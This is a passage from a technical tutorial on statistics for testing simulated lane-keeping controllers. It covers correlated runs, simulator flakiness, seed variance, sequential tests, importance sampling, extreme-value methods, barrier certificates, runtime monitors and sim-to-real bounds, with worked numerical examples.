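Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same route. It is zero if one outcome does not help to predict the other, and one if all runs on a route end the same way. For n runs with m on each route, the effective number of episodes, meaning how many independent episodes would carry as much information, is

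n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from adding up the outcomes on one route. If each outcome has variance σ², the m runs contribute m · σ² to the variance of the total, and the correlation ρ between pairs of runs adds m · (m − 1) · ρ · σ². The variance of the total is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs.

With 100 runs on 24 routes, m is about 4.17. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number of runs is 100 / (1 + 3.17 × 0.5), or about 39. A correlation of 0.5 is strong. If 20% of all runs include a violation, a second run on a route has a 60% chance of a violation when the first run had one, and a 10% chance when the first had none. PoSafeNet's obstacle-avoidance test also used 24 cases for its 100 runs, although its correlation may differ.

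| Runs | Routes | Effective number of episodes, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 24 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |

Another 900 runs on the same 24 routes add only eight effective episodes, and the total can't exceed 24/0.5 = 48 however many runs are added. Adding new routes helps much more. If all ten episodes at level 2 of the invented test used one road, they would count as fewer than two effective episodes for a claim about roads in general.

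A test without violations provides no estimate of ρ, because all the outcomes are identical. The cautious choice is to set ρ to one and count each route once. For 100 clean runs on 24 routes, this raises the 95% upper bound on the violation rate from about 3% to about 12%.

### Four sources of variation

Outcomes can differ because of the route, the disturbance draw, the simulator or the training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). To measure how much one of these sources contributes, a tester has to repeat that part of the test while holding the others fixed.

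| Source | What to repeat | Claim that it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The test of one network on many different routes | How often the car would leave its lane on other roads |
| Disturbance draw | The same route and starting state with new noise or gusts of the same level | The violation rate at that level, as opposed to the result for one gust pattern |
| Simulator | Exactly the same run, with every setting and random draw fixed | Whether a single recorded pass or violation is reproducible |
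| Training seed | The whole training, followed by the same test | How safe the networks from this training method usually are |

A test of one trained network therefore supports a claim about that network, not about the training method. This limitation is a problem when a paper concludes that its training method is safer than another, but not when the developer plans to install that exact network in a car.

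Suppose K trained networks all drive the same r routes, with d new disturbance draws per network and route and s exact repeats of each draw. The variance of the overall violation rate is then approximately

V_train/K + V_route/r + V_draw/(K · r · d) + V_sim/(K · r · d · s)

where each V is the variance from one source. (This assumes that no network has special trouble with particular routes.) Take invented values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.02, which add up to 0.16, the variance of a single outcome at a violation rate of 20%. One network on 24 routes with four draws each gives a standard error of 11.5 percentage points for the training method. Ten times as many draws reduce it only to 11.0 points, whereas training five networks reduces it to 6.6. For a claim about the one network, the first term drops out, and the original test already has a standard error of 5.6 points.

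### Simulators that do not repeat themselves

One of these sources, variation between runs with identical inputs, can remain even in simulation. Many driving simulators run on video-game engines, which their makers design mainly for performance. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that these engines are seldom deterministic.

Bulat and colleagues ran the same scenario variant with the same seed five times in CARLA and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, when the physics engine diverged. Five runs are enough to show that the outcome can change, but too few to estimate reliably how often it does. Since the runs were identical up to the collision, any earlier lane crossing would have been identical too. This fault therefore matters most in lane-keeping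 tests that continue episodes after a collision.

Other faults do not need a collision. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a CARLA test in which a car with a conventional controller drove normally in one run, but in another left the road, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building.

A test is hard flaky if repeated runs sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Soft flakiness is the difference between the highest and lowest values of a measure, such as the closest distance to another car, over the repeated runs. Across five combinations of simulator and driving system, the share of hard flaky tests ranged from 1% to 74%, with the lowest share in the combination that tested only lane keeping. This suggests that hard flakiness is rare in simple lane tests but can be much more common when the scene includes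 traffic.

The share of flaky scenarios also depends on the simulator. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive. One known cause is concurrency, in which several parts of the software run at once, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026). That study also covers a controller that generates its actions partly at random, so the controller as well as the simulator can make repeated runs differ.

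Some testers discard tests that give inconsistent results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) dropped 1 to 5% of its tests for this reason. This is risky when estimating a violation rate, because the outcome is most likely to change between repeats when the car is close to the lane edge. If the smallest clearance varies by 3 cm between repeats, a drive with 30 cm of clearance will pass every time, while one with 1 cm may pass or fail. Discarding the inconsistent drives would remove these borderline cases from the estimate.

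A better approach is to repeat a sample of episodes, for example 20 of them five times each, and report how many change outcome and how much the smallest clearance varies. Every repeat should count equally towards the violation rate. Amini and colleagues found between 12 and 888 more failures when they ran each test several times and kept the worst result than when they ran it once. Keeping the worst result suits a search for failures, but it would make a violation rate rise with the number of repeats.

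Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found that a MetaDrive simulator reused across episodes keeps some of its state, so an episode's result depends on the ones before it. MetaDrive could also draw new traffic at each reset even when the scenario seed stayed the same. After they fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for every episode, five repeated episodes gave identical results.

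Even a perfectly repeatable simulator can give a different result from another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested three lane-keeping networks in the simulators Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG, with each network trained on data from all three. On one 70 m road with three bends, a network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

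They then searched for roads on which a network failed in one simulator and drove a sample of these roads five times in each of the other two. On average, the network failed in all ten drives on only 47% of the sampled roads. The other 53% were not necessarily harmless, because a single drive without a failure was enough to exclude a road from the count. Still, a violation found in one simulator may come from that simulator's physics or images as much as from the controller.

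### What changes when the same method trains again

The MetaDrive experiments show how much training alone can change the result. Tetteh and Fleming used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for exceeding a safety budget, to train networks to drive in traffic. For half of the networks, they added a small reward from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description such as "the car is staying centered in its lane". They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its safety cost exceeded four times the budget. The task was broader than lane keeping, and the test scenarios came from the same pool as the training ones.

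A second set of networks was meant to test a change to the extra reward, but the change never took effect. The second set therefore accidentally replicated the first, using the same training method and the same tests.

| Setting | Original catastrophe rate | Rate in the repetition | Difference | Range across all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3 networks) | 25.2% (5 networks) | 7.5 points | 8–50% |
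| Medium | 28.0% (5 networks) | 21.2% (5 networks) | 6.8 points | 6–44% |
| Hard | 19.4% (10 networks) | 27.6% (5 networks) | 8.2 points | 0–48% |

The average rates differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points even though the method was the same, and the rates for individual networks ranged from 0 to 50% across the three settings. On the hard setting, both sets included four of the same training seeds, but the average rate for those four seeds differed by 11.5 points between the sets, so reusing a seed number did not reproduce the network.

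This makes the paper's main result less certain. On the hard setting, the extra reward appeared to cut the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%, a drop of 12.2 points (95% interval 3.2 to 21.8). Including the five repeated networks raises the rate with the extra reward to 22.1% and shrinks the drop to 9.5 points. Part of the drop may also come from cars that hardly drove, since episodes with no safety cost and little reward were more common with the extra reward and were concentrated in two networks.

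With only one pair of networks, the conclusion would have depended on the training seed. The extra reward seemed to reduce the catastrophe rate from 60% to 18% with seed 456, but to increase it from 14% to 40% with seed 789. Each of these figures comes from 50 episodes, and running more episodes would not have resolved the contradiction.

The effective number of episodes can be calculated the same way for networks as for routes. The ten networks without the extra reward drove 50 episodes each on the hard setting, and their catastrophe rates imply a correlation of about 0.06 between episodes driven by the same network. Even this small correlation reduces the 500 episodes to an effective number of about 130 for a claim about the training method. The true number is probably lower, because all ten networks drove the same 50 scenarios.

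### Resampling whole routes or seeds

A bootstrap that resamples whole groups instead of single runs can give an interval that accounts for such groups. For a test with several runs per route, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw as many routes as the test had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn route, take all of its runs, and take them twice if the route appears twice.
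3. Compute the violation rate over these runs.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

In a hypothetical test with five runs on each of 20 routes, there are 20 violations in 100 runs, all on five routes (5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 violations). Resampling individual runs gives an interval of about 12 to 28% for the violation rate. Resampling whole routes widens it to about 5 to 37%, because the rate in each resample depends heavily on how many of the five difficult routes it includes. The 100 runs estimate the violation rate about as precisely as 24 independent runs would.

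What to resample depends on the claim. Bulat and colleagues resample runs within each scenario variant, which suits their question about where an agent fails in that scenario. The same interval would be too narrow for a claim about other roads. Tetteh and Fleming resample whole training seeds, so their intervals account for variation from retraining but not from choosing 50 other scenarios. A claim about both new networks and new routes requires resampling the networks and routes separately, then using the runs from each combination drawn.

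### Why three training seeds give a wide interval

Resampling works poorly when there are only three groups. Drawing from three catastrophe rates with replacement gives only ten different sets of three, none with a value outside the observed range. On the easy setting, Tetteh and Fleming had three networks per method, and the extra reward raised the average catastrophe rate by 18.7 points. Their bootstrap interval, from 5.3 to 35.3, excludes zero, but a t-interval from the same six rates, assuming equal variance, runs from about −8 to 45. In an exact test, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, however large the difference, because six networks can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways.

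For a few paired seeds, the t-interval is the usual choice:

mean difference ± t · s/√k

Here k is the number of seed pairs, s is the standard deviation of their differences, and t is a multiplier that grows as k shrinks. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide a worked example in *MOVER*. MOVER is an addition to a driving network that gives extra weight to parts of the scene that matter but barely move, such as a waiting pedestrian. They trained the driving agent BridgeDrive with MOVER and with a control version that weights all parts equally, using three training seeds for each. Every network drove the same 220 routes in CARLA.

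| Training seed | MOVER's driving score | Control's driving score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.61 | 96.25 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 95.83 | 95.48 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 97.12 | 96.02 | 1.10 |

MOVER scored higher with all three seeds, by 0.60 points on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.43 and the t multiplier for three seeds is 4.30, so the 95% interval is 0.60 ± 1.07, or −0.47 to 1.67. The large-sample multiplier of 1.96 would have given 0.12 to 1.09, which misleadingly excludes zero. Winning all three comparisons is not strong evidence either, because if the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all three a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues accordingly describe the gain as consistent in sign but not statistically resolved.

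The multiplier is so large because three values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. Adding a few more seeds quickly reduces the multiplier and increases the divisor √k.

| Training seeds | Multiplier t | Half the interval's width, in standard deviations |
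|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the width of the interval. If MOVER's mean gain and standard deviation had stayed the same, the interval with five seeds would have excluded zero. Adding routes would have reduced only the part of the spread that comes from having a limited number of routes.

Another comparison in *MOVER* has a much narrower interval. Li and colleagues measured how far planned paths deviated from recorded driving in 150 traffic scenes, and MOVER's average error was 39 mm smaller than the control's. Resampling whole scenes gives an interval from 30 to 47 mm. But they trained only one network of each kind for this comparison, so the interval accounts for the choice of scenes but not for how much the difference would change if they retrained both networks.

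## Getting more evidence from a limited number of simulations

Testing more episodes, routes and training seeds takes more simulation time. Several methods get more evidence from the same simulation time by stopping a comparison once the result is clear, concentrating episodes on dangerous conditions, using near misses, or replacing some simulated driving with mathematics. Each method adds an assumption that the tester has to justify.

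### Stopping early without inflating the error

Testing repeatedly as episodes accumulate raises the chance of a false positive. For example, a tester might compare two controllers on ten episodes each, find no significant difference, run ten more and test again. If the controllers are equally safe, five evenly spaced tests at a 5% threshold will find a false difference about 14% of the time, and ten tests about 19% (in large samples). Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, applied Barnard's test repeatedly as simulated results came in, and it produced more false positives than its threshold allows.

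A sequential test is designed to account for repeated checks of the results. The simplest version compares one controller's violation rate with a limit. Suppose the tester wants to show that the rate is below 5% and expects it to be about 1%. A running score starts at 1 and is updated after each episode. An episode without a violation multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and an episode with a violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The tester accepts the controller as soon as the score reaches 20.

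If the true rate is 5% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and Ville's inequality implies that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. A controller can pass with 73 episodes and no violations, or with 113 episodes and one violation. A fixed-size test needs 59 and 93 episodes respectively, so checking the score after every episode requires about 20% more in these cases. But checking this way lets the tester continue after an unlucky violation without starting again.

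STEP, a method from Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, compares two controllers by whether they pass or fail each episode. It requires independent episodes, a permitted error rate α and a maximum number of episodes per controller, N.

1. Before the test, a program lists every pair of success counts that the controllers could have after one episode each, after two, and so on up to N. It computes how likely each pair would be if the controllers were equally good.
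2. At each episode number, the program marks as many pairs as possible as stopping points. The total chance of a false decision has to stay within a budget that grows by α/N per episode.
3. The tester runs one episode with each controller, looks up the two counts and stops if they are at a stopping point.
4. If the test reaches N episodes without a decision, the comparison stays open.

Snyder and colleagues compared two robot-arm controllers on three simulated tasks, with up to 500 trials per controller and task and an error rate of 1% per task. They also ran two older sequential tests: SAVI, which stays valid without a maximum number of trials, and Lai's test, which relies on a large-sample approximation.

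| Success rates | STEP | SAVI | Lai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% and 38.6% | 36 | 33 | 36 |
| 40.0% and 56.4% | 131 | 192 | 125 |
| 0% and 3.0% | 225 | 329 | 417 |
| Trials per controller, all tasks | 392 | 554 | 578 |

A fixed-size test would have used 1,500 trials per controller. STEP needed over 160 fewer trials than either older test, with most of the reduction in cases where success was rare. Those cases matter most for lane keeping, because telling a violation rate of 0% from one of 3% is the same problem with success and failure swapped.

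Sequential testing no longer reduces the number of trials when two controllers have similar success rates. In a test on a real robot arm, 100 trials of each controller were not enough to decide between observed success rates of 59% and 68%, and Snyder and colleagues calculate that a confident decision would need a maximum of about 500. A sequential test also gives a poor estimate of the difference between controllers, because it tends to stop when the observed difference happens to be large, which usually exaggerates the true one.

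### Why a graded measure can decide sooner

Two controllers that both finish an episode without a violation get the same pass-or-fail result, even if one kept 0.5 m of clearance and the other 0.05 m. Recording the smallest clearance in each episode preserves that difference.

Suppose this clearance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 m, and averages 0.40 m for one controller and 0.30 m for the other. Their violation rates are then about 0.4% and 2.3%. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 570 episodes per controller if we compare violation rates, but about 36 if we compare clearances.

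Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced a sequential test for such measures called N-SCORE. It needs independent episodes and a score between 0 and 1. For lane keeping, the score could be the smallest clearance divided by 0.9 m, with negative values set to zero. After each pair of episodes, the test updates a running total that starts at 1:

X(n+1) = X(n) · [1 + b · (r_B − r_A)]

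r_A and r_B are the two controllers' scores, and b is a number from 0 to 1 that the test sets from earlier results only. The tester concludes that B is better once X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. With b = 0.5, an episode in which B keeps 0.5 m of clearance and A keeps 0.2 m multiplies X by 1.17. Two equal scores leave it unchanged.

The test data came from robot-arm tasks, each scored on a scale of six to eight levels by how much of the task the robot completed. The totals below cover both controllers and count an undecided task at its full allocation.

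| | Fixed size | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five tasks on real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

In simulation, each method's total includes 400 trials on one task that neither method could decide. On the other four tasks, the graded score reduced the number of trials from 880 to 198. The saving came from the score rather than a better test, since N-SCORE needed 1,488 trials when it used pass-or-fail results.

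The guarantee is that if B is no better than A, the chance of declaring it better is at most 5%. Snyder and colleagues instead word their theorem as a limit on the chance that B is no better once the test has declared it better, but their proof doesn't establish that.

A higher average score doesn't guarantee fewer violations, because high scores elsewhere can offset lane departures in the average. The tester should choose the score before the test and report violations separately.

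### Importance sampling for rare violations

If violations happen mainly in rare conditions, most ordinary episodes reveal little about them. Importance sampling runs the rare conditions far more often than they occur and then corrects for it. It needs f(x), the probability of conditions x in ordinary driving, and g(x), their probability in the test. The violation rate in ordinary driving is then estimated as

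p̂ = (1/n) · Σ I(i) · f(x(i)) / g(x(i))

where the sum runs over n episodes, and I(i) is 1 if episode i includes a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one ordinary episode in 1,000 has a strong gust, and the tester runs 200 episodes, each with a one-half chance of a strong gust. A violation with a gust has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a violation without one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 100 episodes have gusts and 100 don't, with 40 violations among the gusty episodes and none among the others, the estimated violation rate is 40 × 0.002/200 = 0.0004, or one violation in 2,500 episodes. Its standard error is about 0.00006. Ordinary sampling would take about 125,000 episodes to reach the same standard error.

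This precision applies only to violations caused by strong gusts. A single violation in a calm episode would have raised the estimate to 0.0104, 26 times as high. None of the 100 calm episodes had a violation, but on its own that result is consistent with a calm violation rate of up to 3%, so a claim about all driving needs separate evidence that calm driving is safe.

The method underestimates the violation rate if the test leaves out conditions that can cause violations. Suppose faded markings appear in one ordinary episode in 500 and cause a violation half the time. The true rate is then 0.0014, but a test without faded markings still gives 0.0004, with the same small standard error. Avoiding this requires g to be above zero wherever a violation is possible, which is hard to check for a neural network whose weaknesses the tester doesn't know.

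Weights also become very uneven when the tester changes many random values at once. If each of the 600 steps in an episode has independent normal noise and the tester raises its standard deviation by 10%, each weight is a product of 600 ratios. By the usual measure, about 10,000 such episodes then give as much information as one ordinary episode. Importance sampling works better with a few quantities that apply to the whole episode, such as gust strength or road grip. The report should list the largest weights, because an estimate that depends mainly on two or three episodes is unreliable.

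### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value extrapolation estimates the violation rate from near misses, which are episodes that came close to a violation. Unlike the bell-curve calculation for warning time, it requires no assumption about ordinary driving near the lane centre. It needs the smallest clearance from each episode and a good number of near misses.

1. Choose a threshold u, such as 0.3 m, and count the k episodes out of n with a smallest clearance below it.
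2. For each of these, compute the shortfall, which is u minus the smallest clearance. A violation is a shortfall greater than u.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the shortfalls. This family of curves approximates the far end of most common distributions, provided that the threshold is extreme enough.
4. Estimate the violation rate as

(k/n) · (1 + s · u/b)^(−1/s)

where b is the fitted scale and s the fitted shape. If s is zero, the second factor becomes exp(−u/b).

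If 500 episodes produce no violations, but the smallest clearance falls below 0.3 m in 50 of them, by 0.06 m on average, the violation rate can be estimated by extrapolating from those 50. The estimate depends heavily on the shape assumed for the tail of the clearance distribution.

| Shape s | Scale b that gives the same average shortfall | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.072 m | 1 in 78,000 episodes |
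| 0 | 0.060 m | 1 in 1,500 episodes |
| 0.2 | 0.048 m | 1 in 580 episodes |

With 50 near misses, the standard error of the shape is about 0.14, so the data could easily fit any of the three rows, and quoting the middle row without an interval would be misleading. The method still provides more information than the 500 clean episodes alone, which can only put the rate below about 1 in 170.

The main assumption is that violations are extreme cases of the same behaviour that produces near misses. This is plausible when gusts push the car outwards by varying amounts, but it fails when a network drives well until it misreads a marking. A tester can check the assumption at a disturbance level that produces many violations, by fitting the curve only to the clearances of the near misses and comparing the number of violations it predicts with the actual count. Passing this check doesn't prove that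 the assumption holds at milder levels.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing automates the kind of worst-case search described earlier by using reinforcement learning to train a second program to choose the disturbances. The method requires a simulator in which that program can set the noise and gusts, and a probability for each choice. It does not require access to the internals of the steering network.

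At each time step the program picks a disturbance, the simulator moves the car, and the program's score changes by the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If the episode ends without a violation, the score drops by a large penalty that grows with the remaining clearance. The penalty steers the search towards the lane edge, and the logarithms steer it towards plausible disturbances. If pushes are normally distributed, ten pushes of one standard deviation lower the score by 5 points in total, while a single push of four standard deviations lowers it by 8. If both cause a violation, the ten gentle pushes score higher because they are about 20 times as likely.

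A search can also begin from difficult states. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) computed a controlled invariant set for a car at 20 m/s with 0.9 m of room on each side. From every state in this set, some sequence of steering angles keeps the car within its limits on any permitted road. The tests started the car on the edge of the set, where staying in the lane is hard but possible. This excludes starting states from which no controller could keep the car within its limits, but computing the set requires fairly simple equations of motion.

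Chou and colleagues tested each controller on straight roads and with two ways of choosing bends. One was a simple rule that bent the road to push the car further in the direction it was drifting. The other solved a game in which bends are chosen to force the car out of its lane, and pushed the car towards the limits when it couldn't yet force a violation. None of the controllers was a neural network. Comma AI, an open-source driving package, was tested both with and without a change to one equation of its vehicle model. For starts on the edge of the set, the table gives the share from which the car left its lane.

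| Controller | Straight road | Simple rule | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive, 2 steps ahead | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Predictive, 20 steps ahead | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Proportional-integral, first tuning | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| Proportional-integral, third tuning | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Comma AI, original | 1.4% | 26.4% | 100% |
| Comma AI, changed equation | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The short-sighted predictive controller had no failures on straight roads but failed from every start when the search chose the bends. These percentages don't estimate violation rates in ordinary driving, where cars rarely start close to losing control and bends aren't chosen to make the controller fail. Chou and colleagues also note that their simplified connection to Comma AI's code may not reflect how the software performs in a real car.

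A search that finds no failures proves little, because another method or more simulations might find some. In the table, neither search method found more failures for every controller, and for the changed Comma AI code the simple rule found fewer than a straight road did. In the same study's cruise-control tests, a random search tool with 100 simulations per search found no failures in 3 to 7% of its searches against six simple controllers, while the game always found some. A search that does find a failure proves only that the controller can fail.

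### A barrier certificate from data

A proof can cover every state in a region, including states that no episode visited. The learned almost-barriers described earlier were checked this way on most of the boundary. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) derives a probability of safety from simulated steps, without requiring the equations of motion.

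Their function B runs the opposite way to the earlier barrier functions, with low values for safe states and high values for unsafe ones. It is never negative and has to meet three conditions:

- B is at most 1 in every starting state.
- B is at least λ in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the average of B over the noise rises by at most c in one step.

After H steps the average of B is at most 1 + cH. Since B is never negative, it can't reach a high value often without raising that average, and so

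probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − (1 + cH)/λ

The method samples states at random, simulates one step from each many times with new noise each time, and finds the B that meets the conditions at every sample by the largest margin. To cover the states between samples, it needs a limit on how fast the conditions can change from one state to another, and the margin must exceed the largest change possible between samples.

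In the lane-keeping example, a car travels at 5 m/s for three steps of 0.1 seconds. Salamati and colleagues used 6 million states with 3,000 noise draws each, or 18 billion simulated steps. They obtained λ = 14.04 and c = 0.57, which give a safety probability of at least 0.80 over the 0.3 seconds, with 90% confidence. The safety probability accounts for noise during a drive, while the confidence level accounts for the chance that an unlucky set of random samples produced a false bound.

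The example is much easier than its name suggests. The steering angle is fixed at 5 degrees, so no controller is involved. The car starts within 0.5 m of the centre, and the unsafe region begins 6 m from it. In 0.3 seconds the car travels 1.5 m forwards and about 0.1 m sideways, with noise of about 1 cm per step. The car's true chance of reaching the unsafe region is practically zero, so a bound of 0.80 is very loose. With the same B, the bound would fall to zero after 2.3 seconds.

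For comparison, 11 episodes without a violation, run from random starts, show with 90% confidence that the violation rate is below 20%. That result describes the average start, while the certificate covers every start in the region. Salamati and colleagues show that a claim about every start is possible without a vehicle model, but it takes far too much simulation for a one-minute episode. The amount needed also rises steeply with precision. With three state variables, halving the allowance for gaps between samples requires about eight times as many sampled states.

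### Guarantees for a camera-based controller

A safety proof for a controller that steers from camera images also has to cover every image the camera might produce. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the camera with a network that generates images from the car's state and ten numbers that represent other variation, such as lighting and road texture.

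1. Draw a starting state at random.
2. Compute bounds on the steering angle over all the images that the generator can produce for that state.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every position and heading the car could reach in the next step.
4. Repeat for K steps. The start counts as verified if the car stays within 1 m of the lane centre in every case.

With N starts, of which V are verified, the probability that a new random start is safe for K steps is at least

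V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

with confidence 1 − δ. Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, so the second term is 0.03, and the bound could not exceed 0.97 even if every start passed. Applying the Clopper–Pearson method to 2,000 verified starts would give more than 0.99 from the same computation. The calculation is cautious in another way too, because the computed bounds cover more positions than the car can really reach. A start that fails the check may still be safe.

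Ma and colleagues also trained networks to pass the check. They added a penalty based on the computed bounds, trained more often from difficult starts and gradually lengthened K. Their networks achieved higher safety bounds than networks trained with three other safe-training methods, both on lane following in CARLA and on a 1:10-scale car in a miniature city. Training for the check makes a network easier to verify, which is useful here because the guarantee comes from the check.

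The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that the generator can come close to every image the real camera could produce. The equations include no side wind or steering error, so the guarantee covers variation in images but not the disturbances in a typical sweep. Ma and colleagues tested the second assumption by searching for the generator's best match to each held-out image. The average error became small, but a small average doesn't limit the worst error, which the proof requires. The lane-following images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels, so the method is not yet ready for a production camera.

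### Monitoring the certificate while the car drives

A certificate from simulation can become wrong when the real car or its surroundings differ from the simulated ones. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks for such errors during the drive with nearly the same running total as N-SCORE. Its B is also low in safe states. B is at least 1 outside the safe set and should not rise on average from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, a car that starts with B = 0.1 has at least a 90% chance of never leaving the safe set.

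At each step the monitor measures the change in B and updates

M(t+1) = M(t) · [1 + q · (B(t+1) − B(t))]

M starts at 1. The monitor chooses q before each change in B, raising it after a run of increases and setting it to zero after a run of decreases. It raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. If the certificate is valid, the chance of a false alarm during the drive is at most α. The changes in B don't have to be independent, so hundreds of time steps from one drive can all count as evidence, unlike when estimating a violation rate.

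An alarm on B itself, set to go off at 20 times B's starting value, would have the same 5% false-alarm limit. But if B starts at 0.1, the alarm goes off only when B reaches 2, and the car may already have left the safe set when B is 1. The adaptive version doesn't depend on the starting value in this way, though it isn't always faster.

In Cao and colleagues' method, the alarm threshold can also change during the drive. Starting with a high threshold keeps brief early fluctuations from triggering alarms, while starting with a low one gives earlier warnings but raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms, from 5% to 13.6% in one setting.

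In simulated systems with valid certificates, the adaptive monitor stayed below its false-alarm limit from every sampled start. It was also tested on a robot arm in 180 runs covering six faults, such as rotated commands or a constant sideways force. The arm left its permitted workspace in 46% of runs without the monitor, and in 11% when alarms stopped the arm. Only 7% of runs completed the task without the monitor and 6% with it, so most of the benefit came from stopping runs that were going wrong anyway.

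The monitor missed some fast failures, in which the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps. In a simulated system that never left its safe set, it also raised alarms in 47% of runs, because a disturbance had made the certificate invalid without causing danger. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of a violation. For a lane-keeping car, the monitor would need state measurements accurate enough to compute B, and a safe response to an alarm. Locking the joints works for a robot arm, but a car at 20 m/s still needs steering while it slows down.

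### Choosing a method

Some of these methods can be used together. A tester can use a failure search to find ways of failing to include in importance sampling, then use a sequential test to compare the repaired controller with the original on new episodes. The numbers below are rough guides drawn from the examples above.

| Method | Question it answers | Simulations needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
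| Sequential test, pass or fail | Is one controller safer, or is its violation rate below a limit? | Tens for a large difference, hundreds for a small one | Independent episodes; error rate fixed in advance |
| Sequential test, graded score | Does one controller score better on average? | Often fewer than with pass or fail | Independent episodes; a bounded score that reflects safety |
| Importance sampling | How often do known rare conditions cause violations? | Hundreds or more | Known probabilities; every way of failing included |
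| Extreme-value extrapolation | How often would violations occur if none has occurred yet? | Hundreds, with 50 or more near misses | Violations are extreme cases of the near misses |
| Failure search | Can the controller fail, and how? | Hundreds to many thousands | Adjustable disturbances; a useful measure of closeness to failure |
| Barrier certificate from data | How likely is safety from every start in a region? | 18 billion single steps for 0.3 seconds | A known limit on change between samples |
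| Verified camera controller | From what share of starts is the car safe for K steps, whatever the image? | 2,000 computed starts, plus data for the image generator | Exact equations of motion; a generator that covers all real images |
| Runtime monitor | Does the certificate still hold during this drive? | None beyond those behind the certificate | An existing certificate; an accurately measured state |

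## How far simulated results carry over to real roads

A narrow confidence interval from simulation predicts the results of more episodes in the same simulator, but not necessarily how a real car would behave. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, every episode contains the same error, so running more episodes can't average it out.

### A bound with a mismatch term

Let q_sim be the chance of a violation in a simulated episode and q_real the chance in a real episode under the same nominal conditions. The simplest allowance for a wrong simulator is

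q_real ≤ q_sim + α

where α is the mismatch term, the most by which the real chance can exceed the simulated one. It covers everything the simulator gets wrong, from tyre forces to the look of the lane markings, but only as far as the error changes the outcome. If the simulator makes staying in the lane harder than it really is, α can be zero.

A tester never knows q_sim exactly and has only an upper bound from a limited number of episodes. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove that adding α to that bound gives a bound on the real chance with the same confidence. With α at 2 percentage points, clean tests of different sizes give these 95% bounds:

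| Simulated episodes, none with a violation | Bound on q_sim | Bound on q_real |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 7% |
| 299 | 1% | 3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

Beyond a few hundred episodes, most of the bound on q_real comes from α, and further simulation barely lowers it.

Leaving α out is a bigger problem in a large test than in a small one. Suppose a controller leaves its lane in 1% of simulated episodes and 3% of real ones. By another formula in the same paper, the ordinary 95% upper bound from 300 simulated episodes falls below the real rate about 65% of the time. With 3,000 episodes, it falls below the real rate almost every time, because the bound gets closer to the simulated rate of 1% as the number of episodes grows.

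The size of α also depends on the disturbance level. Suppose the simulator understates side wind, so that real wind at any level pushes the car as hard as simulated wind a quarter of a level higher. On the curve fitted earlier to the invented test, this raises the chance of a violation from about 1% to 2.7% at level 1, and from 41.5% to 67.5% at level 2. α is then about 2 points at level 1 and 26 at level 2, so a sweep needs a separate α for each level.

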